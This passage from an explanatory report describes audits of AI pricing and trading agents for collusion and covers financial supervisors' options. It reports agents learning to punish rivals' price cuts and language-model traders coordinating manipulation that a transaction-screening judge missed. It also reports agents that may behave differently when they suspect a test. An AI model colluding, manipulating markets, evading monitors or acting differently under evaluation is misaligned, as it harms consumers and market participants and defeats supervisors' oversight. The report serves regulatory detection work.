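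A response above zero may be a best response to the lower price rather than punishment. In the game above, the best response to $1.93 is $1.66, and the best response to a price 10% lower is about $1.59. A seller that cares only about the current round would therefore lower its price by about 0.4 times the size of the cut. Tran and Yu calculate this best-response baseline for the prices in each market. It usually lies between 0.29 and 0.44, and only a response clearly above it counts as punishment. They also check whether the forced cut is profitable, but this is less informative because a cut can lose money even against a rival that only best-responds.

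The audit includes three other checks:

- Placebos are agents with no reason to collude, such as a model told to maximize only the current round's profit. Qwen3-32B followed best-response cuts by 0.51 per unit, which was above its baseline, but its placebo followed them by 0.48. Its response was therefore not a sign of punishment.
- In a change of scale, the researchers multiply costs and customers' valuations by ten, as if the market had switched currency. Equilibrium prices rise tenfold and the index stays the same, whether or not the sellers collude. If the index moves, the agent is reacting to the numbers themselves.
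- Positive controls are agents known to punish, which the test should catch. Qwen3-8B, told to answer any large cut with one round at the Nash price, responded by 1.72 per unit, and the cut lost money.

### The same profits with and without punishment

Tran and Yu used the test to study what language models learn from practice. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to set prices by trial and error. The model played in groups of eight parallel games, and training made a price more likely if profit from that round onward was above the group's average. Different copies practised against different rivals. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced a 10% price cut. The table shows the first training run for each rival, with profits and gains as multiples of one round's Nash profit.

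| Practised against | Price | Profit | Rival's response per unit of the cut | Gain from the cut over nine rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | $1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater | $2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The model that practised against itself learned to add 50 cents to its cost in almost every round, regardless of what its rival did. Tran and Yu call this kind of rule a habit. When costs and valuations rose tenfold, the model still added 50 cents, although the Nash markup was then $4.73, and its profit fell to about a tenth of the Nash level.

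Tit-for-tat copied any price cut one round later, so the model trained against it learned to keep its price at $2.00. Tran and Yu call an agent "deterred" if it keeps its price high because its training rival punished cuts, but it doesn't punish other agents' cuts. When a deterred agent plays a copy of itself, either one could profit by undercutting, and the other would not respond. All three training runs had this result.

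The cheater charged the price with the highest joint profit, but from the third round on it undercut that price by 10% to 25% about half the time. The model learned to copy the cheater's last price, becoming a tit-for-tat player. Paired with a copy of itself, it charged almost the same price and earned almost the same profit as the deterred model, but it matched the forced cut in full. When Tran and Yu put the two kinds of model in one market, the test correctly identified the one that matched cuts.

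The result for the cheater-trained model is fragile. Prices collapsed in two of the nine training runs. In the other seven, the pairs kept prices high and matched a 10% cut, but the cut lost money in only four. In the other three, the sellers took turns charging the low price, so the one that had cut first was cheaper every other round and profited from the cut. Even in the first run, cuts of up to 5% were profitable.

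The model learned to match a cheater's price because doing so was profitable in the next round, and this happened to deter its twin. The matching is therefore also not evidence that the model planned to protect a cartel. Tran and Yu count any response that makes a price cut unprofitable as enforcement, even if it comes from a simple copying rule.

A price well below both the Nash price and the cheater's price would have stopped the cheater from undercutting for ten rounds. Early in a game, starting this price war would have earned the model about one round's Nash profit more than matching the cheater's price. The model never learned to do so because it almost never tried, with only 5 to 23 attempts in about 40,000 responses to a cut in each training run. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to start the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had thirty times as much practice.

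### Models with instructions and no further training

Tran and Yu also tested nine language models that were told to maximize profit but had no special training in pricing. Many of these models' prices depended on the currency. Qwen3-8B had a price index of 1.86 at ordinary prices and 0.98 when everything cost ten times as much, and Mistral 7B's index fell from 0.75 to 0.09. Tran and Yu call this anchoring, because the models favor certain numbers regardless of what they are worth. In a separate test, they added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the untrained Qwen3-0.6B's instructions. It opened at exactly $1.34 in 51% of games, though it almost never chose that price without the line. An authority that looked only at the index could mistake anchoring for collusion.

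Of the nine agents, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, lowering its price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with a baseline of 0.37. Even so, prices settled at a cartel-like level in only two of its eight games, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. Fish and colleagues had found high prices with the same model in longer games.

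Tran and Yu then returned to one of the two cartel-like games and changed one sentence of the instructions so that only the current round's profit counted. They kept the market history and the model's notes, which included a plan to match price cuts. The model had matched cuts in full under the original instructions, but now it lowered its price by only 0.40 per unit of the cut, about what a best response would be. This is the strongest sign of an optimizer in the audit, because a model that simply followed its written plan would have kept matching. But it comes from four forced cuts in a single game, which the researchers had selected for its high prices.

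### How differences between sellers affect prices

Real sellers are unlikely to use identical agents. Suppose that a seller in the game above expects its rival to answer any cut by charging $1.47 forever. Undercutting gains $7.42 now and loses $11.45 in every later round, so with a discount factor of δ it pays if

7.42 > 11.45 × δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is below about 0.39. One impatient seller is enough to make the high price unstable, however patient the other is. Punishment also requires a seller to notice the cut, which is harder for one that can't see its rival's past prices.

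Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested both predictions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or impatient by telling them how far ahead to look when maximizing profit, and varied how much of the competitors' price history each agent could see.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
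| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

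Most differences between the agents lowered prices. Model size was an exception, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller also raised prices, though the agents took longer to settle.

Two impatient agents charged competitive prices, so the high prices of patient agents cannot come only from a poor understanding of demand. But Keppo and colleagues measured prices without forcing any cuts, so the patient agents may have been punishing each other or merely deterred, like the model that practised against tit-for-tat. They argue that high prices harm consumers whatever the cause. This is true, but the cause affects how long the prices will last, because deterred sellers stop earning high profits as soon as one of them experiments with a lower price.

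How a firm uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues tested two setups in the market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Models that received the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high. In the other setup, models received only a summary and set probabilities for different prices, from which a program drew the prices for the next 25 rounds. Prices fell towards the competitive level when two of these models played each other. A simple search procedure reproduced how they adjusted their prices. It keeps most of the previous probabilities, favours prices that have recently been profitable, and occasionally tries slightly higher ones. A sophisticated model's behaviour in such a market may therefore be no harder to explain than a basic learner's.

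### Whether written reasoning reveals collusion

Language models can write out their reasoning before they choose a price, and a regulator might hope to find evidence of collusion in it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested how well nine models' written reasoning matched their behaviour. They used a separate language model to list the causal links each seller mentioned, such as its competitor's price affecting its own. They then used statistical tests to look for the same links in the record of play, checking whether past values of one quantity helped predict another. They combined several measures of agreement into a score from 0 to 1. The table shows five of the models.

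| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Profit index, three sellers | Agreement between reasoning and behaviour, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 had almost the same agreement score, although one earned nearly the maximum joint profit and the other earned far less than the Nash equilibrium profit. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the score and the profit index was −0.30 and not significant (p = 0.43). Inaccurate reasoning is therefore not a reliable warning of collusion, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

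Lee and Park also checked whether the models' stated intentions matched their prices. They classed each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral from the words it contained, and classed the price the same way by comparing it with the rival's last price. The two matched best for the Claude models, which wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly, so a regulator reading their reasoning could have spotted the coordination. None of the six open-weight models used cooperative language, not even Mistral 7B, whose profits were slightly above the Nash level. Lee and Park reasonably conclude that reading the reasoning cannot be the only safeguard, though it was informative for the most collusive model in the study.

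A pricing agent can also mention price wars without retaliating. In Tran and Yu's audit, up to 16% of the responses from open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation, yet none of those models retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. A forced price cut could distinguish these two cases when the text alone could not.

### What a forced cut can miss

The response to a forced cut may depend on when it comes and what prices were before it. Tran and Yu trained the model by making it start a price war in one of every ten responses to the cheater and rewarding it as if it had chosen to. It learned to start wars by itself, but in three of four training runs it did so mainly in situations like those it had practised in. In the first run, the researchers held both sellers at the price with the highest joint profit, then forced one to cut its price by 20%.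 The war that followed cost that seller nearly four rounds' worth of Nash profit. When both had been charging $2.00 before the same cut, the rival only matched it. An authority that tried a single cut at $2.00 would have concluded that this model merely matches prices.

The test also lasts only one round, so it can miss a seller that punishes only large or repeated cuts. Most of the evidence comes from small models and few runs. The models that Tran and Yu trained had at most 4 billion parameters, and the four successes in nine runs are compatible with a true rate from 14% to 79%. The only model they tested at high reasoning effort through a company's service was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Their results therefore don't show how often more capable agents would punish a cut.

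The need to copy the market is harder to overcome. A developer can usually copy its own agent, and a regulator might require a firm to provide one for testing in a simulated market. Where this is impossible, Tran and Yu suggest that an authority could force cuts in some markets and compare them with similar markets left alone, though the estimates would be less precise. The coffee seller cannot copy her rival, so she would have to rely on random changes to her own price. She would need many of them to average out the noise, and a rival that learns may change its behaviour before she has finished.

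## Supervising AI trading agents in financial markets

A financial supervisor can see far more than a shop owner who watches a rival's prices, because it can require exchanges and firms to report orders, trades and the accounts involved. But it usually can't copy the trading agents, and it has to watch thousands of accounts at once.

So far, few firms let AI agents act alone. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed UK financial firms about their use of agents in all kinds of work. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In *Agents of change*, a speech at a central bankers' forum in June, the Bank's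 deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders are less sure of a quick change. They expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

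### What supervisors fear

Breeden warned that if many agents respond the same way to the same trigger, they could make prices swing more in a crisis. This requires no communication or bad intentions. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, warned in November that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

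Funds run by people also make similar trades at the same time. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes a small number of hedge funds that use similar strategies and a lot of borrowed money. When the conflict in the Middle East made markets volatile, these funds cut their positions, which amplified the swings in UK government bond yields. Similar trades are therefore not evidence of AI or of optimizing, since copies of one fixed rule would also sell together.

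A second worry is collusion. Dealers earn money on the gap between their buying and selling prices, and their agents might learn to keep this gap wide, much as pricing agents learn to keep prices high. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). One theme of his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, as summarized by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), was the danger that a program maximizing profit without constraints would collude or behave in destabilizing ways.

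Agents might also manipulate prices, which a single agent can do alone. Here the agent's aim matters most. US law, for instance, defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Honest traders often cancel orders too, so a cancelled order proves little unless the supervisor can show what the trader intended.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, held a public forum on AI and agentic finance on 28 October 2026, the first in a series it had announced in September (CFTC, 2026). One panel was to discuss whether and how the CFTC's rules apply when autonomous agents trade for people (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). In a speech, the chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a refrigerator that earns a return on cryptocurrency for its owner, and asked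 who is accountable for what such software does (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). He has also indicated that the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice (WatersTechnology, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*).

The Bank is considering more direct measures. Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A supervisor could use a circuit breaker without first finding out whether the agents are optimizing, following a rule or malfunctioning, but it wouldn't help against collusion that keeps prices stable. Breeden described cyberattacks as a more urgent AI concern for the Bank than either market collapse or collusion, and the committee considers agents' use in the most important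 financial functions limited so far.

### Which tests the records allow

Market records show when each account placed, changed or cancelled an order, at what price and size, and whether the order was filled. They usually don't show what the trader wanted, what the trade cost the trader, or which model placed the order. A trader that sells 1,000 futures contracts may expect the price to fall, but it may also be carrying out a client's instruction or protecting itself against a loss on something else it owns.

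One account may also contain orders from several agents, and an agent may trade through more than one account. Rival firms may use the same model without knowing it.

The table shows what a supervisor would need in order to answer different questions with the methods from the earlier cases.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did an account suddenly start to behave differently? | Its orders and trades |
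| Do accounts trade more alike than shared news explains? | Orders and trades of all the accounts |
| Did an account respond when an incentive changed? | Orders and trades before and after, and those of accounts that the change didn't affect |
| Did an account do nearly as well as it could have? | The firm's logs of costs, aims and the orders its agent might have placed |
| Would an agent punish a rival for offering a better price? | Copies of the agents and a simulated market |

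The question about incentives is the most useful one a supervisor can answer from market records alone. Exchanges often change their fees. If an exchange raises the fee for one group of contracts but not another, the supervisor can compare how each account trades the two groups before and after, as researchers did with Medicare's payments for dementia. An account that trades less in the contracts with the higher fee is responding to the fee, but the supervisor still has to rule out that a person noticed the change and gave the agent new instructions. If an account's trading doesn't change, its agent may follow a fixed rule, or the fee may be too small to matter.

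The regret audit needs data from the firm, because market records contain neither costs nor the probabilities of orders that the agent didn't place. Even with full logs, it can miss some forms of coordination. Xu and colleagues point out that honest bidders make mistakes, so an audit has to tolerate some regret. In their simulations, bidders whose mistakes moved together had no more regret than honest ones, so an audit that tolerated enough regret to pass honest bidders would have passed them too.

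The paired deviation test needs copies of the agents, which only a developer or a cooperative firm can supply. The Bank is taking a related approach in Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank. The project has language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market to see which design features lead to herding. In a simulation, researchers can change one feature while holding the rest fixed, which nobody can do in a real market. But the results are for those agents in that market, and a bank's own agents may behave differently with other instructions and rivals.

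### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a supervisor screens 10,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to agents that collude. The supervisor's test has a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It will flag 80 of the 100 colluding accounts and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 14% of the flagged accounts will belong to agents that collude.

The supervisor can make the test stricter, but it will then catch fewer of the accounts it is looking for. If the test gives each account a score, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the results are as follows:

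| False positive rate | Colluding accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 10 | 73% |

A second test works better than a stricter threshold. If the supervisor runs another, equally accurate test on the 575 flagged accounts, that test will flag 64 of the colluding accounts and about 25 of the others. 72% of these flags are correct, about the same share as with the strictest threshold, but the supervisor finds more than twice as many colluding accounts.

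This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. An account that hedges against losses elsewhere might look suspicious in any test that uses its orders. The firm's logs could explain those orders, so they are a good basis for the second test. Using the logs only in the second test also means the supervisor would need them from 575 accounts instead of 10,000.

False alarms do less harm if they lead to a question instead of a penalty. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that if the Bank spotted a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. Still, a firm questioned every few months will have reason to complain. If the supervisor repeated the 5% test every month on new data, instead of using a running test like the one for chess, about 46% of innocent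 accounts would fail at least once within a year.

False positives are a bigger problem in tests for collusion, because these tests compare accounts with one another. 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 2.5 million pairs by chance. The same accounts form about 167 billion groups of three. A supervisor therefore can't test every combination and needs a reason to look at particular ones, such as a shared owner.

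Innocent accounts also resemble one another for reasons other than chance. Xu and colleagues found this in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Honest bidders there bid so alike that a screen with a 5% false positive rate could flag only pairs with a correlation above a cut-off somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81, however long the record.

Agents that run on the same language model may be linked much more weakly than that. Xu and colleagues had 20 models bid in a simulated auction, each with three sets of instructions. After they removed everything that an auditor could explain from public information, the bids of two agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, compared with practically zero for agents on different models.

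Even if honest accounts were completely independent, a supervisor would need about 2,200 auctions to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.053 between two accounts. But if 1,000 agents placed orders of similar size with this correlation between every two of them, their combined buying or selling would typically be about seven times as large as if they acted independently. The 0.053 figure comes from a simulated auction, and nobody has shown that it applies to real markets. If it did, a supervisor who tested pairs of accounts would find almost nothing while the agents together moved the price.

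### Ordinary transactions in a suspicious episode

A supervisor may also miss misconduct by looking at transactions one at a time. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated exchange with ten trading agents that could message each other, all based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers gave the agents different roles, some with instructions to manipulate the market, but let the agents work out the details. They ran the simulation eight times, for 72 rounds each.

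In half of the runs, a language model acted as a judge and allowed, flagged or blocked the agents' proposed transactions. Its input contained the proposal, a limited summary of earlier events, and up to five of the agent's own earlier messages, but not the messages sent to the agent or exchanged among the other agents. When it identified a transaction as possibly part of misconduct, the judge usually flagged it and let it through. After a block, the agent could try again and the other agents could carry on.

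Li and colleagues then combined the messages, transactions and changes in the agents' holdings from many rounds of one run. Together, the records showed a coordinated attempt at manipulation, although a single transaction could look ordinary. The judge could not have detected this pattern from the information it had, however good its judgement.

The experiment doesn't show how often agents would manipulate a market on their own, because the researchers told them to. Li and colleagues picked the run as an illustration and don't present it as typical. The experiment also doesn't give the judge's false positive rate or power, because nobody had an independent list of which transactions were part of a scheme.

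It does show which records an investigator needs. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. At the lowest, messages or proposals fit a known kind of misconduct. At the next, the agents' holdings also change as one would expect. At the highest, the evidence also shows that somebody else lost money or could not sell as a result. The researchers found it hard to get from one level to the next because their records had no identifier linking a proposal to the change it produced in an account. When several transactions took place in the same round, they could not tell which one had caused the change.

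Two of the researchers separately read all 576 rounds and agreed about whether a round was relevant in 563 cases. A supervisor could not do this by hand for a whole market. The CFTC is building its own AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*, and such a system could read far more than a person could. It would have the same limits as the judge if it received only transactions.

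### Agents that suspect a test

A supervisor that gets copies of the agents can test them in a simulated market, but they may behave differently there, for example if they notice signs that the market is artificial. Breeden mentioned evidence that some models already behave differently in tests, citing *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* by the UK AI Security Institute.

An agent that suspects a test may still behave as it would have otherwise, but the supervisor can't tell from the test results whether it did. Suppose an agent punishes 90% of its rivals' price cuts when it believes the market is real, and 10% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 95% of the time, the supervisor will see it punish only about 14% of them, and may conclude that the agent is harmless.

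Comparing a market with its copy doesn't solve this problem, because the agent is in a test in both. The difference between them measures how the agent responds to a price cut in a test, which may not be how it responds in a real market. Good behaviour in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. An agent that punishes price cuts even though it suspects a test has shown that it will do so, at least under those conditions.

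How often an agent suspects a test will depend partly on how convincing the simulation is. Li and colleagues replayed real hourly prices but hid the dates so that the model could not easily recognize the period and recall what came next. A firm could instead run a copy of its agent on live prices without sending the copy's orders to the exchange. The market would look real to the copy until it noticed that its orders never moved prices. The firm would also learn nothing about how rivals respond to the agent, which a test for collusion has to measure.

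A supervisor could instead compare the agent's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour in the real market. If the agent widens its bid-ask spread after a certain kind of shock in the market but not in the simulation, the simulation has missed something. The supervisor would need to know which real orders came from that agent.

### Logging and identifying agents

This may currently be hard to establish even inside a firm. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to work out which system started a transaction, which customer or organization it acted for, and what authority it had. The committee also sees open questions about who is liable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. A label on every order naming the agent and its operator would identify which system started the transaction, and a log of the agent's instructions and permissions would help with the other questions.

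Labels would also let supervisors count the independent traders in a market. Xu and colleagues argue that this is a more realistic goal than detecting conspiracies, because a conspiracy and the lawful use of several identities can look the same in the bids. They found that 40 bidding identities in the Ethereum auctions belonged to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator raised the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration that sums the squares of market shares, to about three and a half times its previous value. If labels also named the underlying model, a supervisor could see how much of a market depends on one company's model. Tests on pairs of accounts are unlikely to reveal this.

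A useful log would record the model's version, its instructions, the information it received, its notes and its order. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes up 20 kilobytes, a year of trading fills only about 50 gigabytes. The regret audit also requires an estimate of what else the agent might have done, which takes a lot of computing. A language model's output doesn't normally include the probability of each possible order, so the firm would have to give the model the same information many times and count the answers. Estimating a probability of 5% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 120 repetitions, or 1.2 million a day if the firm did this for every decision. A supervisor would have to settle for a sample of decisions, and the work would still burden small firms more than large ones.

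Firms can also object that their logs would reveal their trading strategies and their clients' business. A supervisor that collected logs from every firm would attract hackers, at a time when the Bank is most worried about cyberattacks. Publishing which model each trader uses could do harm, since rivals might learn to predict or coordinate with it.

Supervisors can meet some of these objections by asking for less data. Firms could keep their own logs and hand over only the parts about flagged transactions. Each day, the supervisor could collect a short digital fingerprint of each log, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would no longer match if the firm rewrote the log after a complaint. Labels could be codes that only the supervisor can read. The burden on firms would then depend mainly on how often the supervisor's first test raised a false alarm.

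A supervisor cannot be sure from logs what an agent is trying to achieve. Logs show the objective the firm gave it, but Breeden warned that agents' objectives may drift from their original goals. The pricing experiments showed that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal whether it colludes. A firm can leave an agent unlabelled, or a customer can let one trade through an ordinary personal account. To find those agents, a supervisor would have only their orders and trades.
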